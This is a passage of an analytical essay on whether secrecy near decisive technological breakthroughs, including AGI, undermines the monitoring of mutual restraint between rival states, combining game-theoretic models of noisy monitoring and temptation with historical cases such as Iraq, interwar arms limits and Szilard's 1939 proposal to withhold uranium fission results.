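# Secrecy near technological breakthroughs and the monitoring of mutual restraint

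## The claim and its three parts

Rival states or companies sometimes hold back from building something dangerous because each expects the other to do the same. Arms control treaties are the best-known case. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states. Other rivals hold back without signing anything. In either case, each side has to judge from incomplete evidence whether the other is holding back.

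In a hypothetical case, two countries could each build a weapon that would give its first owner a large and lasting advantage, but neither is building it. Scientists in both countries have published their work in the field for years, and each government reads the other's journals for warning signs. Then the scientists in one country stop publishing. Their government may have started to build the weapon, or it may only have decided that the results are too useful to share or that publishing them could reveal the location of a laboratory to someone who might bomb it. The other government has to decide quickly why they stopped, because if building has begun, it falls further behind with each month it waits.

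A pessimistic argument holds that such silences multiply just when they do most harm. It has three parts, and each could be false while the others are true:

1. States and developers conceal more as a decisive capability comes close.
2. Their concealment makes the other side's evidence less informative.
3. Poor evidence and a large reward for cheating together bring restraint to an end, sometimes although nobody has cheated.

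Sarah Kreps makes a similar claim in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. She argues that uncertainty causes miscalculation more than capability does, so the uncertain years before AGI are more dangerous than its arrival.

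*Restraint* here means not developing or building something because one expects a rival to hold back too, whether by treaty or tacitly. A *decisive capability* is one whose first holder can expect a large and lasting advantage. *Monitoring* is everything one side uses to judge the other's compliance, including inspectors, satellites, spies, scientific journals and products on public sale. An *alarm* is a signal that looks like cheating, whether or not anyone cheated. Monitoring is *imperfect* if it sometimes raises an alarm about a rival that is complying and sometimes misses one that is cheating, as nearly all real monitoring does. *False suspicion* is the belief that a rival is cheating when it is not. *Temptation* is the one-time gain from cheating while the other side still holds back. *Collapse* is the end of mutual restraint, whether through cheating, false suspicion or an open decision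 to leave.

### Four reasons to go quiet

A state that has broken an agreement will want to hide the violation, but a state that has complied may also have reasons for secrecy. It may want to protect a lead it won through permitted work. It may want to keep know-how from third parties. James Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues, expects the larger danger from AGI to come from individuals and small groups gaining weapons of mass destruction, and a government with that worry has reason to withhold its methods from everyone, including its rival. A compliant state may also fear attack. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, lists concealment among the ordinary defences of an AI programme, because an attacker has to find the programme before it can target it.

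Of the four motives for secrecy, only the wish to hide a violation involves cheating. Outsiders see the same closed site and the same lack of journal papers in every case, and one organisation can easily have several of these motives at once.

Fear of attack is also the best reason to expect secrecy to rise near a breakthrough. Mueller thinks a preventive strike is most likely when one competitor seems about to win the race and become far more powerful. The leader therefore has the most to hide just when its rival most wants reassurance. As Mueller writes, "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure."

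How strongly a silence suggests cheating depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the silence is when a state is cheating than when it is honest. If a cheating state would go quiet nine times in ten and an honest state one time in ten, the ratio is 9 and silence is strong evidence of cheating. But if the honest state has good reasons of its own for secrecy and would go quiet eight times in ten, the ratio drops to about 1.1. Silence is then almost no evidence, and at a ratio of exactly 1 it would be none. The danger is that the rival keeps interpreting silence as if the ratio were still 9.

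### Why an honest state refuses inspectors

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why states so seldom limit their arms, because enough access would expose any cheating. An honest state could, it seems, prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. Their answer is that access also reveals other things, so inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also learn how to attack it.

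Coe and Vaynman build this into a bargaining model in which one state may arm and the other watches. A deal has to meet a transparency requirement, which is that cheating must not pay:

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k + \delta\lambda\,(W - V)$$

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. Cheating costs *k* now and produces the new weapon with probability λ. Success is worth *W* to the cheating side, compared with *V* if the other side catches and punishes it. The left-hand side is what the cheating side puts at risk. *S* is the most the other side can offer as a reward for compliance, out of what both save by avoiding an arms race or a war. The cheating side forfeits *S* if the weapon appears, or if the attempt fails and monitoring catches it, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ < 1 discounts the future. If the temptation grows, τ has to grow too.

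The deal also has to meet a security requirement, which creates a trade-off between transparency and security. Greater openness raises τ, but it also gives the watching state more military information, and beyond some point that state would do better to exploit that information than to keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if some level of openness is both high enough to make cheating unprofitable and low enough for the inspected state to allow safely. Where information leaks quickly, no such level exists.

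Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed no militarily useful information, a deal could hold however great the temptation, even if one side could quickly acquire a decisive weapon and the other could respond only slowly. The parties would tighten monitoring until it sufficed. In this model, temptation therefore ends restraint only when something prevents monitoring from being tightened enough, which is why the third part of the claim needs both poor evidence and high temptation.

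In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman also prove that a state with no deal in place stays closed to protect its position in a conflict, not to hide its arming, since in the model everyone already knows that it will arm.

False suspicion cannot arise in the main model, because monitoring can miss a cheat but never flags an honest state. A footnote adds only that false alarms would make deals harder to sustain, since a state might then be punished even though it complied. The model also has nothing that makes concealment increase as a capability draws near, so evidence for that has to come from the historical record.

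### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three settings whose arms races, by their count, make up almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries.

From 1990 to 2003, the United States tried to establish that Iraq had given up weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing inspectors, almost always at presidential palaces or at sites of the Special Security Office. That office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam Hussein's life, at a time when Washington was encouraging coups against him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the refusals as proof of hidden weapons. American intelligence had so little direct evidence that its conclusion in 2002 rested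 almost wholly on the presumption that Iraq was good at hiding things and that finding nothing was therefore unsurprising.

Candour did not help much either. When Iraq disclosed the extent of its past biological weapons work in 1995, inspectors and American leaders became surer that it had more to hide. *The Icarus Trap*, in War on the Rocks, recounts this pattern, which the scholar Malfrid Braut-Hegghammer calls "the Cheater's Dilemma". After the invasion, David Kay, who had led the search for the weapons, told the US Senate that "we were almost all wrong", an admission quoted at the start of SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*.

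This is good evidence that false suspicion can arise from secrecy that has an innocent, or at least different, motive. Coe and Vaynman also claim that there would have been no war without the trade-off. That seems too strong, because it assumes that Washington wanted only proof of disarmament, and by their own account Washington was working to overthrow the regime. The Iraq case also did not involve two equals restraining themselves, and Iraq was not close to a breakthrough in 2003, so the case cannot show whether secrecy rises near one.

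Between the world wars the great powers agreed to limit large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Warships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count them, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Conscripts and aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military use. Inspection could have dealt with this problem, since the Allies had supervised German disarmament closely and thought the supervision worked. Britain refused inspection of its own forces to hide how weak they were, which is one reason a state may go quiet. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it if inspectors revealed the weakness.

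Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own. The exception that Coe and Vaynman examine most closely is the 1987 treaty abolishing land-based intermediate-range missiles, which were small, mobile and hard to see by satellite. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anytime, anywhere, then decided it could not accept them itself because Soviet inspectors would have seen American stealth technology and radar. Later talks succeeded with narrower access and a sensor at the factory exit that could detect a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. The temptation and the weapon stayed much the same while the method of inspection changed. This is the most hopeful of the three cases because it suggests that better inspection methods can ease the trade-off.

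### Technologies that resist inspection

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two properties of a technology to explain why states agreed to limit warships but not aircraft. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell the technology's military uses from its civilian ones. *Integration* is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors must look closely at a technology with low distinguishability, and if its integration is high, a close look also exposes a great deal of unrelated information.

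Nuclear technology has only the first problem. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so verifying restraint requires inspections. But nuclear sites are separate from the rest of a country's military and economy, so inspectors learn little about either. States have therefore accepted intrusive nuclear inspections. Technologies with both problems fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". Of the 24 weapon technologies they examined, they place five there for at least part of their history: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology and space systems. States reached almost no agreements on technologies in this zone, and the chief exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no adequate means of verification. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to wreck it, and in the late 1970s Soviet negotiators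 repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons.

The two theories overlap, but they explain one success differently. A missile freeze failed in 1964, and limits on missiles followed in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the missiles had also changed. They had moved into hardened silos while space rockets still launched from open pads, so analysts could tell the two apart. In both accounts monitoring became more informative, but the change Vaynman and Volpe describe did not require better monitoring instruments.

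Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, is a little less pessimistic, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of power in a building that satellites can see. But the same chips may serve commercial products, intelligence work and the military. Daley describes a loop in which a state restricts access because it fears spying, the restriction leaves its rival in doubt, and the rival demands more access, which revives the fear. Engineers have proposed ways to prove compliance without exposing secrets, but Daley expects these to slow the loop but not break it. He also notes that a state with a decisive lead would have no incentive to accept monitoring.

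### What would count as evidence

To show that concealment rises near a breakthrough, a case study must establish when people inside the programme came to believe that the capability was near, and when they cut back what they published, sold or let others inspect. For AI companies, part of the evidence is the *internal-public gap*, the difference in capability between a company's best internal model and its best public one. Secrecy that began long before anyone thought a breakthrough was close, or that followed a war or a diplomatic quarrel, is weak evidence for the claim. Continued openness counts against it. In Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe expect commercial incentives to keep AI breakthroughs public, though they warn that a visible commercial industry could also provide cover for military work.

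Whether monitoring became less informative depends on what the rival knew. A government can classify everything and still hide little if its rival can learn the same things from satellites or informants. The best evidence is a series of the rival's intelligence estimates from before and after secrecy increased, which historians can compare with what the government was actually doing. In the later estimates, they would look for wider ranges of error, more false alarms and more real work that the rival missed. If the silence itself correctly tipped off the rival, that would count against the claim that monitoring became less informative.

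Collapse is the hardest part to establish, because the evidence has to show whether the people who ended the restraint left because they suspected the rival or cheated because they expected nobody to notice. Coe and Vaynman attribute the end of the interwar naval treaties to political change in Germany and Japan, which perfect monitoring would not have prevented. Restraint that survives years of bad information also counts against the claim, although it leaves fewer records than a crisis does. To establish that a suspicion was false, historians also need the records of the accused, which tend to become available decades later or, as in Iraq, after an invasion.

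## How noise and temptation combine

Coe and Vaynman's main model has no false alarms, so two honest rivals in it can never stop cooperating by accident. Economists had already studied that kind of accident in cartels, whose members agree to keep output low but cannot see how much the others sell. In Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), each firm watches only the market price, which drops if somebody overproduces but also if customers happen to buy less. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all compete for a fixed time before they resume colluding. The threat of a price war keeps each firm to its quota, but weak demand occasionally starts one even though no firm has cheated.

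Rivals who hold back from developing a weapon have much the same problem, since they want to deter cheating but have only an unreliable signal of it. A simpler game than Green and Porter's shows how the quality of the signal and the size of the temptation to cheat interact. Its central formula comes from *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991).

### Building the game

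In each period, say each year, two rivals choose whether to hold back or cheat. Payoffs are measured against an open race, which pays each side 0. If both hold back, each gets π. A side that cheats while the other holds back gets π + *g* in that period, where *g* is the temptation. The side that holds back alone gets less than 0, so each would rather race than be the only one to hold back.

Both sides see whether there is an alarm, but neither sees what the other did. An alarm has probability *p* if nobody cheated and a higher probability *q* if somebody did. The likelihood ratio *L* is *q*/*p*. A payoff one period away is worth δ times as much as the same payoff today.

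If nothing followed an alarm, both sides would cheat. They need a rule, and a simple one is that after an alarm restraint ends for good with probability α and otherwise carries on as before. (Governments do not draw lots, but they can rarely be sure whether a given alarm will be the one that brings an agreement down.) Let *v* be the average payoff per period from restraint, including the risk that a false alarm ends it:

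$$v = (1-\delta)\,\pi + \delta\,(1-\alpha p)\,v$$

The first term is this period's payoff, and the factor 1 − δ turns a stream of payoffs into an average. The second term is the future, which is lost if a false alarm brings collapse. A side that cheats once gains *g* now but raises the probability of an alarm from *p* to *q*. Cheating does not pay if

$$\delta\,\alpha\,(q-p)\,v \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,g$$

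On the left is the added risk of collapse, multiplied by what a collapse would destroy. Honest rivals want α as low as possible, because false alarms hurt them too, so they set it where the two sides of the inequality are equal. Then δα*v* equals (1 − δ)*g*/(*q* − *p*). The honest pair's expected loss from false alarms is *p* times that amount, or (1 − δ)*g*/(*L* − 1). Putting this loss into the first equation and dividing by 1 − δ gives

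$$v = \pi - \frac{g}{L-1}$$

A rule that reacts to alarms punishes honest rivals *p* times for every *q* times it would punish a cheat. If the rule deters cheating by making a cheat lose *g* more on average than an honest side, the honest side still loses an average of *g*/(*L* − 1) in every period. That loss is a ninth of the temptation at *L* = 10 and equals the whole temptation at *L* = 2.

The discount factor has dropped out, so patience does not make restraint more valuable. In many repeated games it does: sufficiently patient players can get close to full cooperation, a result known as the folk theorem. Kim and Obara (2023), in *On the Value of Information Structures in Stochastic Games*, point out that the theorem naturally fails for rules that treat both sides alike, as this one does. Patience matters here only through the punishment probability that the rule requires:

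$$\alpha = \frac{(1-\delta)\,g}{\delta\,(q-p)\,v}$$

If this comes out above 1, even certain collapse after every alarm would be too weak a deterrent.

### Four cases

Suppose π = 1 and δ = 0.9. In calm times, the temptation to cheat is worth half as much as one period of restraint, and alarms are ten times as likely when somebody cheats as when nobody does. In the other cases, the temptation is larger, the alarms are less reliable, or both.

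| Case | *g* | *p* | *q* | *L* | Value of restraint, *v* | Punishment probability, α | Chance per period that a false alarm ends restraint, α*p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm times | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.7% |
| Higher temptation | 2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 3.2% |
| Worse signal | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 11.1% |
| Both | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | −1 | none works | restraint never starts |

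Restraint is possible in the first three cases because the required punishment probability is below 1. It would last about 150 periods on average in calm times, about 30 with the higher temptation and 9 with the worse signal. With both changes, the formula gives −1, which is worse than an open race, and no value of α or δ can make the agreement work.

A government that studied temptation and noise separately would badly underestimate their combined effect. Raising the temptation alone lowers the value of restraint by 0.17, and worsening the signal alone lowers it by 0.44. If these losses simply added, restraint would still be worth 0.33. Together, the two changes lower its value by 1.94, about three times the sum of the separate losses, because the formula multiplies the temptation by the loss from noise.

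Restraint can also fail abruptly. With the good signal, the rivals can withstand a temptation of up to about 2.8. At that limit, every alarm must end restraint, yet restraint is still worth 0.69 per period to both rivals. A slightly larger temptation makes restraint impossible. With the bad signal, the limit is about 0.64, barely above the calm-time temptation. Noise and temptation multiply whatever the inputs, but these magnitudes depend on invented ones.

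### Alarms that everyone knows are false

Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, because the rule makes cheating unprofitable. Both sides know this, so they know that any alarm is false, but they may still end restraint when one comes. Green and Porter write that in their model "no firm ever defects from the cartel", and their firms join the price war knowing that weak demand caused the low price. If they ignored low prices, a firm could overproduce without starting a price war, and the cartel would collapse. Once each firm expects the others to compete, competing is its best reply.

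A signal that is sometimes wrong and a rule that requires a response to it are therefore enough to cause collapse, even without false suspicion. This is hard to accept in full as an account of governments, though. Two governments that both know an alarm was false have every reason to meet and agree to continue their restraint, and if they expect to do so each time, the threat no longer deters either of them.

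Price wars in Green and Porter's model are temporary, and the race in this game can be too. Suspending restraint for *T* periods after every alarm deters as well as ending it with probability α, provided that 1 − δᵀ = α. The suspension must last just over one period in calm times, nearly eight when only the signal is bad, and between nine and ten when only the temptation is higher. A cartel can survive an eight-year price war, but two states that race towards a decisive capability for eight years may be unable to return to restraint, because one of them may already have the capability.

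### Adding suspicion

Real governments are never certain that a rival has no reason to cheat. The rival may value winning more than anyone supposed, or its leaders may think the agreement is about to fail anyway. By Bayes' rule, an alarm should multiply a government's odds that the rival is cheating by *L*. A 5 per cent suspicion is odds of 1 to 19. An alarm from the good signal raises those odds to 10 to 19, or 34 per cent, while one from the bad signal raises them only to 2 to 19, or about 10 per cent.

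A noisier signal thus makes each alarm less frightening, at least to a government that knows how noisy it is. The more serious damage is that a rival's honest behaviour becomes much less reassuring. If suspicion starts at 30 per cent and a period passes without an alarm, it falls to 18 per cent under the good signal but only to 24 per cent under the bad one. To get back down to 5 per cent, the government needs four quiet periods in a row from the good signal or eight from the bad one. An honest rival would produce four in a row about 81 per cent of the time under the good signal, but eight in a row only 17 per cent of the time under the bad one.

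The initial suspicion also matters more than the alarm. A government that starts at 30 per cent suspicion reaches 46 per cent after an alarm from the bad signal, while one that starts at 5 per cent reaches only 34 per cent after an alarm from the good signal. Initial suspicion rises mostly because of temptation, since each side can see how much the other would gain by cheating. So if false suspicion grows as a decisive capability comes close, that is probably because governments start out more suspicious and then cannot find anything to reassure them.

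All of this assumes that the government updates correctly. If the signal has deteriorated and analysts still treat it as good, they will put the probability of cheating at 34 per cent after an alarm that justifies only 10 per cent, and they will face four times as many false alarms as before. After two false alarms in a row, they would put the probability at 84 per cent when the evidence supported 17 per cent.

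### What makes a signal better

Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, proved in general that better monitoring widens the range of outcomes players can sustain. The result uses the statistician David Blackwell's definition of "better", under which one signal is better than another if adding random noise to the first can reproduce the second. Kim and Obara call the noisy version a garbling.

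The bad signal in the four cases is a garbling of the good one. A clerk who receives the good signal could reproduce the bad one by passing on 62 per cent of its alarms and inventing an alarm in 18 per cent of the quiet periods. The clerk would then report an alarm 20 per cent of the time when nobody cheats and 40 per cent of the time when somebody does, as the bad signal does. Rivals with the good signal could always hire such a clerk, so any arrangement that works with the bad signal is also available to them, and they usually have better options.

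Kim and Obara show that, for very patient players, a signal that rarely appears can be better than one that is always on, if it is clear when it does appear. In the calm-time game, suppose monitoring catches a cheat only one time in twenty but gives a false alarm only one time in a thousand. *L* is then 50 and restraint is worth 0.99, more than with a signal that catches half of all cheats. At a discount factor of 0.9 the arrangement fails, because punishment would need a probability of 1.15. At 0.95 it works, with a probability of 0.54. Monitors who wait for near-proof can therefore do better than monitors who react to every rumour, as long as the rivals care enough about the future and a single act of cheating cannot settle the contest.

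More information can make cooperation harder. Kim and Obara report a 2015 result by Kloosterman in which better advance information about the next period's conditions can reduce the scope for cooperation, and a 2018 result by Sugaya and Wolitzky in which transparency can hinder collusion among firms that each see a private signal. Both are consistent with Kandori's theorem, which concerns public signals about hidden actions in a game with unchanging stakes. Kloosterman's result is more worrying for rivals near a breakthrough, because much of what they learn is about how tempting it will be to abandon restraint next year rather than what the other side did last year.

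### When slower reports help

Abreu and colleagues found that making players more patient, letting them act more often, and giving them information sooner all have the same effect when monitoring is perfect. When monitoring is imperfect, more patience still helps cooperation, but the other two changes make it harder if the interest rate is low.

For example, in the game with the calm-time temptation, the bad signal and a discount factor raised to 0.99, restraint is worth 0.5 if reports arrive every period. If the reports instead arrive in pairs, every second period, and restraint is at risk only when both show an alarm, its value rises to 0.75. The threat deters cheating in either period, but honest players risk collapse once every two periods instead of every period. Pairing the reports fails at the original discount factor of 0.9, because double alarms are so rare that even certain collapse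 after one would not deter cheating.

Governments can do something similar by counting actions that look hostile. Escobar and Llanes (2015), in *Cooperation Dynamics in Repeated Games of Adverse Selection*, study players whose private circumstances change over time. An action that looks hostile may only mean that a player's circumstances have changed, so the others forgive it, but they start to punish once the number of such actions becomes suspiciously high. That seems a sensible way to treat a rival that goes quiet because it fears an attack. But it is slow, which is dangerous if a cheat can win before the other side starts to punish.

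### Temptation that rises, and collapse that both sides expect

The four cases hold temptation constant within each game, but temptation presumably grows as a decisive capability gets closer. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, examined cartels whose members are more tempted to undercut each other when demand is high. In a boom, a firm that undercuts the others captures a large market immediately, while its later punishment depends on profits at normal demand. The cartel therefore colludes less, lowering its price until undercutting is no longer profitable, and no price war follows. Rotemberg and Saloner found support for this in cement prices, the railroads of the 1880s and the car industry of the 1950s.

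Rivals could copy the cartel by permitting more as temptation grows, for example by allowing research but still banning construction. A cheat then gains less over a rival that has done part of the work itself. This works only if restraint can come in degrees. Rotemberg and Saloner also considered firms that can only collude fully or compete fully, in an earlier version of the article, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984). Such firms know that collusion cannot survive high demand, so they expect competition, and this expectation is "sufficient to fulfill their prophecy". Because they will earn less in booms, they have less to lose from punishment, so collusion also fails at some lower levels of demand where it would otherwise have held.

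*Collusion Over the Business Cycle* interprets the original result as one about temporary shocks and shows that the pattern can reverse when fast growth tends to continue, because the value of future cooperation then rises along with the present temptation. The same could happen with a dangerous technology. If both sides fear it more as it gets closer, π rises as well as *g*, and restraint depends on the ratio between them. But the increase in π would have to be large. With the higher temptation and the bad signal, the rivals could sustain mutual restraint only if it were worth about 3.1 per period instead of 1.

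If both sides know the exact period in which restraint will end, it fails from the start. In the last period before the end, there is no future cooperation to lose, so both cheat. Because both expect this, they also have nothing to lose by cheating one period earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every period back to the present.

When the date is uncertain, as it usually is, the damage is only partial. Suppose the rivals are in calm times but expect a critical stage, in which restraint cannot survive, to begin next period with some fixed probability. With the good signal, a 10 per cent chance cuts the total discounted value of restraint from 9.4 to 5.0 and raises the punishment probability needed after an alarm from 0.13 to 0.28. Restraint remains possible until the chance reaches about 40 per cent with the good signal, but only until about 7 per cent with the bad one. When rivals can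 barely observe each other, even a modest expectation of a critical stage can therefore make restraint impossible today, whether or not that expectation is correct.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes one way an end date can arise. Two countries pause AI development, with the follower six months behind the leader. Their stocks of chips keep growing during the pause, so a follower that breaks the agreement later catches up sooner. At the start it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position, but after two years of compliance it would need only 5.7. The leader must detect the breach and respond within that time, so monitoring must intensify as the pause goes on. In Gan's example, after month 18.9 monitoring costs more than either country gains from the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that date to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from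 the start.

Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the date itself is not very informative. The mechanism is more persuasive, because it works without any change in the visible gap between the countries or any increase in secrecy. In a repeated game, knowing that the pause will fail in month 19 would weaken it in month 6, but Gan solves each review date separately, with fixed payoffs, so this effect is absent from the model.

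### What the game leaves out

A cheat in the repeated game gains *g* and then has to live with the consequences. A decisive capability might let it escape them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model an AI agreement in which cheating starts a race that one side wins for good. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and the value of losing at 0. The agreement is stable if

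$$U(W)\,\bigl(1-P(\text{doom})\bigr)\,P(W\mid D) < 1$$

where *U*(*W*) is the value of winning, *P*(doom) is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe for both, and *P*(*W* | *D*) is the probability that the first side to cheat goes on to win. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, a state would need a 74 per cent chance of winning before cheating paid. If winning is worth 2, 56 per cent is enough. Monitoring helps here by being fast, since early detection keeps the cheat's chance of winning near one half. Aarne and Petrie assume that any detected violation ends the agreement, and they acknowledge that real conduct runs along a continuum that includes refusing a single inspection.

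The repeated game also does not allow a frightened state to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses signalling games in which one state is about to gain a decisive advantage and tries to convince another that it will not abuse it. If it fails, the other may strike first. One could add such a war to the repeated game by making collapse worse than a race. The required punishment probability would then fall, since a worse outcome deters more, and collapse would become rarer. The expected loss from deterrence would remain *g*/(*L* − 1), because each collapse would do proportionately more harm.

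In the game, both sides see the same alarm, as Green and Porter's firms all see the same price, but intelligence services see different things and keep them secret. When one government leaves the agreement because of a private alarm, its innocent rival sees only an unexplained exit, which itself looks like cheating. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, describes such games as mathematically much more complex, because the players have no common information they can use to coordinate.

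Punishment may be less wasteful than the game implies. Green and Porter assume that a cartel cannot single out a suspected firm, so a price war hurts every firm. With two states, an alarm usually implicates one of them. The suspect could offer compensation or accept extra inspections so that both sides keep the agreement. This wastes much less because it shifts benefits from one side to the other instead of destroying them.

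Finally, the game takes *p* and *q* as given. Secrecy by an honest state raises *p*, and a cheat that hides more carefully lowers *q*. The bad signal in the four cases reflects both changes. The formula shows how much harm such a shift would do, but it gives no reason to expect one as a capability gets closer. Governments also tend to spend more on spying when more is at stake, which could raise *L* again.

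## Uranium research, 1939–1942

In early 1939 physicists published nearly everything they learned about splitting uranium. By the summer of 1940 those in Britain, Germany and the United States were publishing almost nothing about it, which makes uranium research a good first test of whether secrecy rises as a decisive capability gets close. Physicists in New York also proposed a small pact of restraint to laboratories in Britain, France and Denmark on 31 March 1939, but it failed about a week later.

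Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered in Berlin in December 1938 that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. Each fission releases energy, but to get a useful amount of it the fissions have to set each other off. That is possible only if a splitting nucleus also releases neutrons that can split more nuclei. If a fission releases ν neutrons on average, and a fraction *f* of them go on to split another nucleus, then each fission causes *k* further fissions, where

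$$k = \nu f$$

If *k*, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, is below 1, the reaction dies out. If *k* is above 1, the reaction grows with every generation, and engineers can either control it in a reactor or let it grow unchecked in a bomb. The fraction of neutrons that cause another fission, *f*, is well below 1 because some neutrons always escape and other nuclei absorb some without splitting. If each fission released two neutrons, half of them would have to cause another fission to keep the reaction going. At an average of three and a half, 29 per cent would be enough. A government deciding whether to pay for uranium research would therefore want to know ν, the average number of neutrons released per fission, which nobody had measured at the start of 1939.

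### Szilard's pact

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) recounts that in 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. British physicists were unenthusiastic. In January 1939, Szilard heard about fission while in New York and revived the idea, this time specifically to keep results from Germany.

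In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Leo Szilard recalls that Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" to his proposal to keep research on chain reactions secret. Fermi explained that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if it means they might die of it. Fermi also thought that publication was basic to scientific morality, but his disagreement with Szilard was partly about how close a bomb was.

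Fission itself was already public. Fermi and Niels Bohr had announced the discovery at a conference in Washington on 26 January, the day before John Dunning, another Columbia physicist, wrote in his notebook that his group would keep its results "rigorously quiet". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) found that a popular science magazine had linked fission to explosives by 11 February. A pact could therefore cover only the next results, on whether fission released neutrons and how many.

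Szilard's first evidence about the French came from a telegram that a Columbia secretary had opened by mistake. Hans Halban, who worked with Frédéric Joliot in Paris, had cabled "Joliot's experiments secret" to a colleague in New York. Szilard concluded that Joliot, the leading nuclear physicist in France, was secretly looking for a chain reaction. He thought Joliot was guarding his priority, as scientists had done for centuries. Joliot's group was working on fission by then, but the telegram was poor evidence for it. Joliot had begun only in late January, after the colleague had left Paris, and Weart could not establish what the telegram was about.

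On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that neutrons from fission might make very dangerous bombs possible, that some physicists in New York were wondering whether to stop publication, and that he would cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own work on fission but not secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable. Joliot's collaborator Lew Kowarski later recalled that the French assumed the idea had been dropped: "We simply published." Their note in *Nature* in mid-March reported that fission does release neutrons.

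Badash and colleagues say this disregarded Szilard's plea, which seems a little harsh because he had promised a further message and never sent it. His silence misled the French, and their silence might have misled him in a similar way.

Columbia's physicists had also found the neutrons, and estimated about two per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to have the journal delay publication. When news of the French note arrived, Fermi saw no point in waiting. Szilard disagreed, because the number of neutrons was still unpublished. He also thought secrecy at Columbia would force Joliot to join in, because "we would know his results and he would not know our results". In the repeated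 game of the previous section, a side that holds back alone always loses, but Szilard was betting that a side that withheld its results alone could gain, at least for a while.

On 31 March Szilard and Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian refugee physicist, cabled a formal proposal to Paris. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, but editors would not print them until everyone was sure the papers could do no harm. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. The date a journal received a paper would show who had made a discovery first, so physicists would be less tempted to rush into print.

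The effort to withhold papers came close to working. In Britain, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft agreed to take part, and *Nature* and the Royal Society seemed likely to cooperate. Bohr went along, though he doubted that a bomb was feasible and that anyone could keep the results from military experts. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to hold back its future papers. John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review*, also joined, and nearly all important American physics papers passed through his office.

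### Why the French refused

Around 5 April Joliot's team replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". They had learned that in February the American press had reported work by Richard Roberts, a physicist in the Carnegie group. Smyth gives a similar explanation in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the American government's official history of the bomb project. He writes that Joliot refused "apparently because" of one letter in the *Physical Review*, submitted before all the Americans had joined. Smyth does not identify the letter, but it was presumably the one in which Roberts's group reported the neutrons it had found.

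If that was the reason, a false alarm ended the pact. Roberts had observed delayed neutrons, which the fragments of a split nucleus emit over the following seconds. These are too few to sustain a chain reaction alone, and Szilard considered the result harmless. A news agency, Science Service, had added to the confusion on 16 March by reporting that the French discovery merely confirmed Roberts's. Weart thinks the French had very probably seen this report. It would have looked to them as if the Americans had already published the sensitive result and taken the credit.

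But Szilard corrected the mistake the next day. He cabled that Roberts's neutrons were harmless and that Roberts's group had promised to cooperate, and asked whether the French would now delay their papers. Joliot answered the same day: "my opinion is to publish now". Unless he disbelieved Szilard, the false alarm cannot have been his main reason for publishing.

Weart found several others in the participants' papers and recollections:

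- Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle.
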